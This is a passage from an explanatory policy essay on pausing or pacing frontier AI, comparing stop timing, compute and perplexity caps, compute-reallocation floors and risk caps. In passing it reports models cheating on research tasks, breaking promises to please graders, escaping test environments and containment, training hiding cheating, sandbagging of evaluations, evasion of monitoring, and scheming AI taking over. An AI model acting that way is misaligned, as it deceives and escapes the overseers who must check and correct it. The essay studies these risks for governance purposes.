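where a and b measure how much computing power and algorithms each contribute. Everything is proportional to g, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. If it had been doubling every six months, the step from day-long to month-long tasks, a little over four doublings, would take 2.2 years. It would take 4.4 years with half the growth in computing power and nearly nine with a quarter.

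Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its own computing power. Slower growth in computing power alone delayed month-long tasks at 80% reliability by seven years, compared with the trend continuing. In the same model, if computing power stopped growing entirely, the length of tasks AI can complete would eventually stop growing too. On this evidence, holding chips constant would achieve much of what is needed to hold capability constant.

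A serious gap in the evidence is that the model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, so it can't be used to predict whether one would occur. Past data don't settle the question either. Computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which gives little indication of how one would grow without the other. Whitfill and colleagues ran some experiments that fit their theory, but they describe this support as limited. METR's later evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress is a reason to doubt that the past relationship between computing power and time horizons will last.

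Readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* disagreed about what past software progress implies for the future. In their discussion, they attributed 91% of that progress to two changes, both of which became more valuable as developers spent more on chips. One reader concluded that software progress would become very slow once the number of chips stopped growing. Another replied that nobody knows what a third such change would do.

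A freeze on chips would help show whether limiting computing power is enough to hold a plateau. If time horizons lengthened more slowly once computing power stopped growing, governments would have reason to think the freeze was enough. If time horizons kept lengthening at the old pace, the agreement would also need strict limits on algorithms and on how many AI systems companies could assign to finding new ones.

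## Whether to stop now or at human level

Governments that could hold a plateau would still have to decide when to begin it. Most of the plans described so far would begin it when AI reaches human-level research ability. Grace and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, would begin it now.

Stopping now and stopping at human level could be months or years apart. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, team members give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. They agree that aggressive slowing should start by roughly then. Some think starting now is clearly good, while others think it is neutral or only slightly good.

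### A lead that a company can spend only once

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops today, the rival catches up in about six months, and the company has no lead left to use for a stop in 2028. It therefore wants to stop when each month of stopping is most useful. That is probably late in development, when its AI systems can do much of the safety research and its staff can study systems similar to the ones they fear.

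In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a limit on how late to stop. He would hand safety work, including the strategic decisions, to AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate it, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to take over. He would probably choose systems no more capable than top human experts, which might already work more than 30 times faster than people. Beyond some level, which he thinks is not much above the minimum, he expects extra capability to make a good handover harder even if the systems don't scheme.

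The minimum is hard to pin down. Greenblatt tentatively thinks the AI systems would not need to learn new things as well as the best human experts do. If they did need to, they would probably be far better than people in most fields by then, since they train on so much more data. A company that waited for the minimum would in that case already be well past human level.

He guesses that after a good handover, the AI systems, with about a month of lead, would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. But he thinks that a good handover would be hard to achieve in a rush, that rushing carries huge risks, and that getting more time would be far better. A hurried company can use his argument to decide where to stop, but the argument gives governments that could stop everyone much less reason to wait.

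How much time a stop buys depends on who takes part:

| Who stops | Time it buys | Cost of stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its lead, currently a few months | Uses up the lead |
| All US companies | About a year before China catches up | May use up part of the lead |
| The United States and China | Years, possibly decades | Uses up political patience |

The AI Futures Project, the source of the second row, puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China makes much of its progress by copying American models and algorithms. An early national pause might not shrink the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so China could steal the best model of a company that races ahead. A pause would give the company time to improve its security first.

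### Davidson's guess about a later pause

The argument about spending a lead does not apply to an international pause, but a similar one might. Davidson said he usually thinks of himself as having "limited chips to spend on pausing", where the chips are political will. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He guessed that the later pause could be ten times more beneficial, because AI would by then be capable enough to help solve the problems that motivated it. He called all of this very tentative.

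Davidson was replying in a discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought. Another participant was surprised that the philosopher William MacAskill, who also works there, wanted a pause only after human-level AI, and asked why there could be only one pause. The participant argued that an early pause would build the machinery for a later one, and that developers could use it to make AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy, which are hard to train because nobody can quickly score the answers. Otherwise the later pause might begin with systems that are excellent at mathematics and persuasion but poor at the questions that matter most, and these systems could even set those fields back by producing convincing bad arguments. Davidson thought AI systems had been fairly good at such skills so far, but agreed that systems without them would not speed up the work at all.

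To put his guess into numbers, suppose a one-year pause now produces 1 unit of safety progress and a one-year pause at human level produces 10. If the later pause has a 20% chance of happening without an early one, waiting is worth 2 units on average. The table shows what an early pause is worth, depending on how it changes that chance.

| Chance of a later pause after an early one | Expected progress from both |
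|---|---|
| 30% | 4 units |
| 20% (no effect) | 3 units |
| 10% | 2 units, the same as waiting |
| 0% | 1 unit |

Even if a later pause is ten times as valuable, an early one is worth having unless it lowers the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. If the later pause is only three times as valuable, the early one could lower that chance by 33 points before waiting was better. This calculation leaves out the danger of developing AI up to human level and assumes the two pauses would last equally long. Even so, people who accept Davidson's guess should probably care most about whether one pause helps or hinders the next. He agrees an early pause might make a later one more likely, but worries that people would see no benefit from it and refuse another.

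### Belrose's 2023 argument about test systems

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers make a system safe by noticing how it misbehaves, correcting it and checking the result. Under a pause, they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well.

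Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, which she treated as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked mainly on theory, and she judged that this work, including MIRI's, had done very little to show how to align powerful AI. A reader objected that the failure of one approach is not evidence that its replacement will succeed.

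Some of what has happened since supports her. If researchers had stopped at GPT-4, they could not have run the o3 experiments or built the automated researchers described earlier. Davidson also thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful.

But a stop in late 2026 would leave researchers with much more to study. Current models cheat on research tasks, break promises when they expect their grader to reward it, and have escaped from test environments. Researchers can't yet reliably remove these faults from these models, so a shortage of test systems no longer seems to be the main limit on their work.

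Belrose also trusted training more than later evidence justifies. She thought a model could almost never hide a secret plan from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and expected training to remove such plans. Baker and colleagues later found that training can hide cheating, which is some evidence against her view, although they targeted the model's written reasoning and not everything inside it.

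Her warning about chips has held up better. She calculated that if chips kept doubling in performance for their price every 2.5 years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. She feared that developers would start using the faster chips all at once when the pause ended. Davidson's estimate of 10,000 times as much computing power in ten years, which also counts the growing number of chips, makes the problem look much worse. This is a reason to limit chips no matter when a pause begins, but it is not by itself a reason to pause later.

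### Whether anyone could stop in time

Grace's main objection to waiting is that people can't stop at the moment they decide to. One reader of her essay listed the steps an international pause would require. Advocates would win over the public and politicians, and specialists would work out details such as how to track chips. Governments would then negotiate, probably fail, and negotiate again. The reader guessed that any agreement would take effect two years after the negotiations. If the earlier steps took only one year, an effort that began in December 2026 would produce a pause in December 2029, later than some of the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder.

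A national stop could happen much faster. Another reader thought the US government could get 80% of the way by telling the big American companies to stop and working out the details later. The AI Futures Project agrees that the government could act with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make the pause cheaper and more effective. Grace's objection is therefore much stronger against waiting to start an international agreement than against waiting to impose a national stop.

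Delay also does more harm once AI systems do most AI research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week, so if a government took a month to enforce a stop, about four years' worth of progress would happen first. Policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), expects even faster progress once AI research is fully automated, with gains that took three to six months in 2026 arriving at least every 24 hours. The limits on computing power described earlier make this doubtful, but a regulator would struggle to keep up with even a tenth of that speed.

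Another advocate of stopping immediately, writing in June 2026, compared AI to a runaway train heading into fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. To brake at the last moment, people would have to know where the cliff is, brake before reaching it, and make sure nobody disabled the brakes before then. The writer doubted all three. Tests for dangerous abilities focus on threats people have already thought of, such as biological weapons, but the writer argued that a much smarter AI could pose threats nobody has considered, just as a much better chess player wins with moves the opponent did not foresee. The writer also argued that stopping is getting harder as AI companies grow richer, more chips come into use, and more of society depends on AI.

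The comparison overstates how much people need to know to stop safely at human level. They need good evidence that AI at that level can be contained, and they don't need to know exactly where the danger begins above it. But the events of July 2026 are not encouraging on this point either, because OpenAI wrongly believed it had contained a model that was well below the level at which most plans would stop.

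Grace also expects one pause to make the next easier. She thinks many people oppose a pause mainly because they believe it is impossible, and that a successful one would change their minds. OpenAI's experience slightly supports her expectation, since the company stopped a second time within weeks of its first pause. But an escape prompted the second stop, and experience with the first may have had little to do with it.

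Readers of her essay were divided. One noted that governments learned a great deal about lockdowns during the pandemic, while many voters became hostile to them. Another imagined a pause that happened when the immediate risk was low, let China catch up and achieved little. This reader thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would help a later one. By the simple calculation above, that would still favour pausing early if an early pause could improve or harm the chances of a later one by about the same amount.

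### Why human level might be a harder place to stop

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (July 2026), Michael Dickens argues that a pause at human level, the stopping point most plans prefer, would be one of the hardest to maintain.

Human-level AI would be extremely valuable, so companies and their lobbyists would fight hardest against a pause just when it was due to start. A company considering a pause on its own would also have to weigh a certain loss of profit against a possible catastrophe, and Dickens expects the lost profit to distort its estimate of the danger.

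He also thinks that AI able to speed up safety work would speed up capability work more, because AI tends to do best on tasks that are easy to measure. The objection to throttling reliance rests on the same asymmetry. The problem is serious, but a plateau with enforced limits on capability research would keep some AI labour out of that research. The asymmetry matters most to a company that plans to stop at human level and finds that each month of delay brings unusually large gains.

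He also worries about secret research, which inspectors would find much harder to detect if one person with the latest model could do the work of a team of specialists. But that person would still need chips. There is evidence that progress depends heavily on computing power, which suggests that a lone researcher would be less dangerous than a government with a hidden data centre, though an unexpected algorithm could change that.

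Dickens offers one substantial argument against his own view. The public already dislikes AI, and people who lose their jobs to it will dislike it more. Their anger might create enough political will to outweigh the companies' interest in continuing. If so, a pause at human level could be easier than one now.

It is hard to know whether he is right, and anger over jobs might not produce the right kind of pause. A government could satisfy displaced workers by restricting AI in offices while letting companies train stronger models for defence or research. Governments in *AI 2040* do nearly the opposite.

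Frightening events may move opinion sooner than unemployment does. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the companies pause at once, quoting their earlier promises to stop if they could not control their models.

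These reactions support the case for waiting, because political will grew as the danger became easier to see. But they were limited, since the employees asked for the ability to slow down later and OpenAI released Astra in September.

### Whether companies would use human-level AI for alignment

Nearly every argument for waiting until human level to stop depends on companies using their human-level AI for safety research. If they don't, most of the benefit disappears. Suppose AI makes each hour of safety research ten times as productive, but a company gives safety 2% of its research effort instead of 20%. The company then gets only as much safety research as it would have got earlier without the AI.

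OpenAI's record of putting resources into alignment is discouraging. According to Fortune, its Superalignment team got far less than its promised share of computing power, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. In August 2026 Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on aligning and controlling AI that improves itself (quoted by Mowshowitz). He wrote that the company had long discussed moving people to this work but still had not, and that hiring could not close the gap quickly enough.

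Shavit gave the figure to the best of his knowledge, and he was counting a narrow kind of work. He excluded fixes for the latest model's most common form of cheating, which help a company ship a product but may let the underlying problem grow. OpenAI's estimate of a 77% rise in its researchers' time on safety and alignment covers a much broader category. Both figures could be accurate if most of the growth went into security, monitoring and short-term repairs.

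The computing power that OpenAI uses for monitoring does not settle whether to stop now or at human level either. It goes to watching models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing power it now monitors.

OpenAI wants its planned automated researcher to advance both deep learning and alignment. The company's managers would decide every day how to divide the system between the two, under pressure from competitors. A plateau would remove some of that pressure, but OpenAI could still use the freed chips to serve customers, as it largely shifted its chips to other models in August.

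The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to about 25%. They would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this share for capability research would pay the full cost but have to give its rivals the benefits. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of the published work, which would make it less relevant to their strongest models. A government could test a 5% rule now, long before AI reached human level, to find out whether companies complied.

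### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI would halt now rather than wait for any such arrangement. Its *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from April 2026, concludes that a global halt is the only sufficient response when AI smarter than people is close and the science of controlling it is immature. MIRI expects such systems to pursue goals of their own and considers extinction the likely default outcome, so it sees little point in moving closer to them to learn more.

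Its other reasons concern preparation. A disaster might persuade governments to stop, but nobody can count on such a warning before an irrecoverable catastrophe. The legal, technical and institutional machinery for a halt could take years to build. Advanced chips are a promising thing to control because their supply chain is concentrated in a few places today, but that opportunity will shrink if governments let the supply chain spread.

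If a halt is politically impossible for now, MIRI would start with an "off switch", meaning the ability to stop dangerous AI projects and verify that none continue. Governments could agree to build this without agreeing that they will need to use it. During a long halt, people could still use narrow AI for medicine and biology, and researchers would have time to understand AI well enough to build powerful systems safely.

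Belrose's objection is strongest here. Researchers could study existing models for as long as they liked, but MIRI does not estimate how long they would need, and without expert-level AI to help, they might take decades. MIRI would accept that delay because it considers the alternative far worse, but someone who thought extinction was unlikely would not.

### Disagreements of fact and disagreements about politics

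Some of the dispute is about what AI systems will do. In the discussion of her 2023 essay, Belrose put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the 2026 statement, guessed a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and stressed that his numbers changed from day to day. Two people this far apart would choose different dates for stopping even if they agreed about everything else. Evidence on how often models scheme, and on whether alignment methods transfer to stronger models, could bring their estimates closer.

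Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to start slowing down now partly because they expect the Automated Coder at different times. Slowing down earlier adds most of its extra time before the Automated Coder arrives, which is an advantage only if much of the danger comes early.

Better AI experiments would do little to settle the political questions, such as whether voters would tolerate a second pause, whether China would join, and whether governments would misuse the powers a pause gave them. Belrose thought the chance of tyranny would be 30–40% if a global pause worked, which worried her far more than a 1–2% risk from misalignment. MIRI believes that cooperation between countries before anyone gains a decisive advantage would keep the risk of tyranny fairly low. Someone could accept Belrose's estimate of the misalignment risk and MIRI's view of the tyranny risk, or the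 reverse.

The case for one company stopping alone depends on both the size of the risk and how competitors would respond. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by continuing whatever the others do. AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected this description in August, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He thought the situation was so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to do capability research at a leading company, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. Irving added that stopping alone would not make sense at every level of danger, and that industry agreements, federal laws and treaties would all be better but might take years. Mowshowitz did not think the danger was yet high enough to justify stopping alone, but he was much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

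Davidson prefers a later pause but wants to prepare for one now. He fears that arguing over the exact date will make any pause less likely, and he supports efforts to bring one closer because the world may need it within two years. The AI Futures Project's members take a similar position. They disagree about slowing aggressively today, but they all want governments to try a moderate slowdown immediately, so that officials learn how to do it before they have to do it quickly.

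## How a ceiling on capability could be set and measured

A government or company that wants to hold AI capabilities at some level needs a rule for deciding whether the next model is above it. People have proposed limits on how well a model predicts text, how much computation goes into training it, what share of a company's chips goes into building better models, which AI systems may help with that work, and how much danger outside assessors think the company is creating. Under any of these rules, companies would have a reason to stay within the limit while improving their models in ways it doesn't cover.

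### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman asked the labs to agree on capability limits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they did so because people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people themselves became more capable.

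OpenAI has proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had described eight days earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain these predictions are on text that was not in its training data.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The product of these is 1/64. Its fourth root, about 0.354, is the typical probability per token, and perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 2.83. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens 80%, 50%, 80% and 50% would have a perplexity of 1.58, and one that gave every correct token 100% would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which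 is 1.04 for the first model and 0.46 for the second.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, OpenAI measures loss on a collection of its own internal code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. At that level, the model is as unsure about each token as a person is about a coin toss.

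Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be, and he expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well on models that have them. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. His version resembles a plateau because developers would not raise capability past the limit until checking improved. But he left the industry to decide both the limit and the milestone.

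In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also works regardless of how much of the research AI systems did. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most methods used to build AI mainly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process, so progress on it explains much of the progress in AI.

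A ceiling based on a model's loss fits Altman and Brockman's aim less well, because they want limits relative to human ability and no loss value corresponds to that. Someone would have to build a model with a loss of 0.70 and test it to find out what it can do.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

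Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
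| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides some outside support, reporting that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, but the timing alone doesn't establish how much of the gain came from it.

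The second drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's worry is also supported by the o3 experiment described earlier, in which more reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its grader. A badly designed ceiling could leave checkers with models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

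This is a strong argument against limiting pretraining alone, but Pachocki's proposal was somewhat broader. He wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he listed advances outside pretraining among its weaknesses. Kaplan would also track the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evasion matters most for a plateau because measuring it directly shows whether people can still check what a model is doing. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and that a solid science of alignment does not yet exist, so it is unclear what score on any of these measures should stop a company.

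### How a company could game a perplexity limit

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a crude trick for getting around such a limit. A company could train an excellent model that never uses the letter "Z". The first time a "Z" appeared in the test, the model would give it zero probability, making its perplexity infinite.

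A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a company takes a model with GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 and trains it to assign a probability of one in a million to a symbol that makes up 1% of the text. Each appearance of the symbol then adds about 13.8 to the loss, which averages to roughly 0.14 over all the text. The model's loss rises to about 1.0, near that of GPT-3.5, although its knowledge is unchanged and a little more training would undo the damage.

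Auditors could counter this by reading the training code and data and by briefly training the model further to bring out hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues think people would probably notice flagrant cheating. They are less sure about cases where it is unclear whether a company is cheating, such as when it trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

Two honest companies could also get incomparable numbers because their software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. If one company's software treats the word as a single token, its model's perplexity on the word is 4. If the other company's software splits it into two tokens, and its model gives each a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2, though both models predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens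 per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues see two more serious problems. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they were not allowed to use, and so build up a stock of unused algorithms. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, since the industry could add to a working standard later, but they would favour it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

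### A limit on the computation used in training

MIRI's proposed treaty, published in November 2025, would limit training compute instead of capability itself. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Smaller runs above 10^22 would be legal but monitored. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 operations, about 20 times the cap, so companies could keep running their existing models but could not build another GPT-4 by the same methods. The cap would hold new models well below today's frontier, whereas most plateau proposals would let companies retrain models at the current level.

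Operations are easy to count. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand of them would reach the cap in about 29 days, and 16 would take about five years. MIRI would therefore require anyone who owns more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored places.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why limits of this kind looked attractive. For several years, capability depended mainly on the scale of pretraining. Regulators could track scale through chips and energy and use it to roughly predict how strong the next model would be.

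The link between training computation and capability has weakened as training has become more efficient. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, then after five years a run at MIRI's cap would match one that uses 3.2 × 10^25 operations today. MIRI would try to prevent this by also banning research that advances towards superintelligence, but that ban would be much harder to verify than a count of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation as a measure because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of AI's contribution to AI research. A better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even when the training run is no larger.

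### Limits on how a company divides its computing power

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for the US government contain four options, two of which govern what companies do with their chips. The simplest is a temporary stop, which the project regards as a stopgap. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still prepare by generating training data before the stop began, and they could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

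The more durable option would require a company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5% directly on them. The safety minimum would start below 25%, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

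A company could get around the 70% floor if an outside firm bought access to its model, used it to produce training data and sold the data back. To prevent this, the project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything their customers did. Auditors with the same access as senior staff would check that companies complied, and the project would also rely on whistleblower protections and perhaps harsh penalties.

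### Why constant floors buy time mostly at low capability

Constant floors slow each stage of progress by roughly the same proportion, and the early stages take longest, so most of the extra time comes early. Suppose that at full speed an AI company would go through four equal steps in capability in 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, because each generation speeds up work on the next. If the floors make every step take three times as long, the extra time falls as follows:

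| Step | At full speed | With constant floors | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 24 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months |

These numbers are invented. Of the 30 months gained, 24 come in the first two steps, and only two come in the last, when models are strongest. The AI Futures Project would prefer the reverse, for the same reasons that a company would save its lead for late in development. With the same 30 months, people would do better to pass quickly through the first steps and stay longer on the last.

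The argument is a little weaker where people, not AI systems, limit the checking. A person reads about as many papers in a month of step 1 as in a month of step 4, and early months would also be useful for building tools and training checkers. But results about a step 1 model may no longer hold at step 4, and a floor can't restore the time people need to recheck them. A government could raise the floors as capability rose, and the project recommends adjusting them in response to measurements. It suggests a single index of capability, with some private tests so that companies cannot prepare for them.

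A company that wanted to avoid stricter floors might train its models to do badly on these tests, a practice called sandbagging. The project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### What the November proposal changed

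*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, offers a more concrete version. It would cap the share of computing power that goes to capability research, beginning with disclosure. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares used for research that does little for capabilities and for classifiers that detect misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

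The most important change for checkers is that Larsen and Dean would have AI systems and people classify every job, so that auditors could tell safety work from capability work. In August the project wanted to avoid that judgement by making companies publish their safety research. Larsen and Dean would count a job as capability research if it had any benefit for capabilities, even when it also improved safety. This makes it harder to disguise capability work, but it would also count some validation against the cap. For instance, researchers may have to train a stronger model to find out whether an alignment method transfers to it, and Larsen and Dean class training more capable AI as capability research.

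A modest classification error would have a large effect. If a company kept to a 15% cap but mislabelled another 5% of its computing power, it would do a third more capability research than the rule allowed.

Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more lasting, such as the US–China deal in Plan A or MIRI's treaty. The cap also weakens as a company buys chips. The company in their example uses 64% of its computing power on capabilities. With a little over four times as many chips, it could do the same amount of capabilities work under the cap. If it doubled its chips every year, it would reach that point in about two years.

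Disclosure is probably the strongest part of the proposal, and it would be useful even without a cap. A company that promises to slow down currently can't prove that it has. Audited figures would let competitors check, and a government that later wanted a limit would have a tested system for enforcing it. Companies could also start publishing the figures before any law required it.

### Letting only older models do AI research

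A third option from the AI Futures Project would limit which AI systems may help build the next ones. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. Companies could still train stronger models and sell them.

The rule slows the loop in which each model helps create its successor. Even if training took no time, a nine-month wait would allow only two rounds of the loop in 18 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted, as Landymore reported, would allow 39. That wait gives staff two weeks to look for problems in a new model before using it to develop the next one, but it would do little to slow an intelligence explosion.

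The project calculates that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the floors at low capability and slower progress at high capability, which is better than the reverse. The rule would also long delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would get each model before the company could use it for research, so outsiders would have time to find its faults. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly may also accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

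To enforce the limit, auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counted as AI research, and companies would have an incentive to present research as ordinary software work. The project thinks the line is workable after some trial and error, but says that exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring might have to be removed if companies exploited them. Without those exceptions, checkers would have to examine a new model using AI assistants that were nine months out of date and could be much less capable than the model.

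### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer that governments limit risk directly, if they could do it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible disaster. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a threshold, such as 1% a month.

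The 1% figure comes from an example in which full-speed progress from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 18 months and has a 75% risk of an AI takeover. The project supposes that careful regulation could lower this risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three frontier companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month has an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them without a takeover is 0.99^54, or about 58%, so the overall risk is about 42%.

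The project stresses that this is an extraordinary amount of danger for a government to permit. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster in question could kill everyone.

Setting the cap by the month creates a further problem. The calculation assumes that the dangerous period lasts 18 months, but the rule is meant to slow development down. If the period stretched to three years and companies used their full allowance each month, the overall risk would be 66%. To hold it at 40%, the cap would have to fall to about 0.47% a month. A limit on the total risk between two levels of capability would avoid this, because a company could take longer without being allowed more risk.

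A risk cap would reward checking more directly than any other design here. A company with a convincing safety case could continue, and one that caught its model sabotaging research would have a reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. Companies would also have a reason to keep a model's reasoning readable, even when a less readable design would be cheaper. Unlike constant floors, a risk cap would tend to provide extra time when danger was high.

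The measurement is much weaker, however. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 2.2%, so the company must change its plans. If it persuades the most worried assessor to say 1.4%, the average falls just below 1%, though nothing about its models has changed. Nobody can show which estimate was right, since a single disaster would leave no chance to gather more data. A government could also use the process to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule about chips. Existing outside reviews offer little to build on, because METR's published risk report gives no numerical estimate. Another of the project's concerns is that a cap on near-term risk gives companies little reason to do long-term alignment research.

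### The employees' letter and a more cautious reading

The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 did not specify a capability level or a measure for the slowdown it asked the US government to prepare for. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counted more than 1,300 signatories and identified three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow it down is a good response.

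IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but less evidence about how much this will speed up AI in general. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. IFP considers the risks plausible and hard to measure. It also warns that a government with no plan might respond to a scare with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

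IFP would define pacing as a conditional rule. Officials would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research, protection against misuse, or spreading existing AI more widely. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

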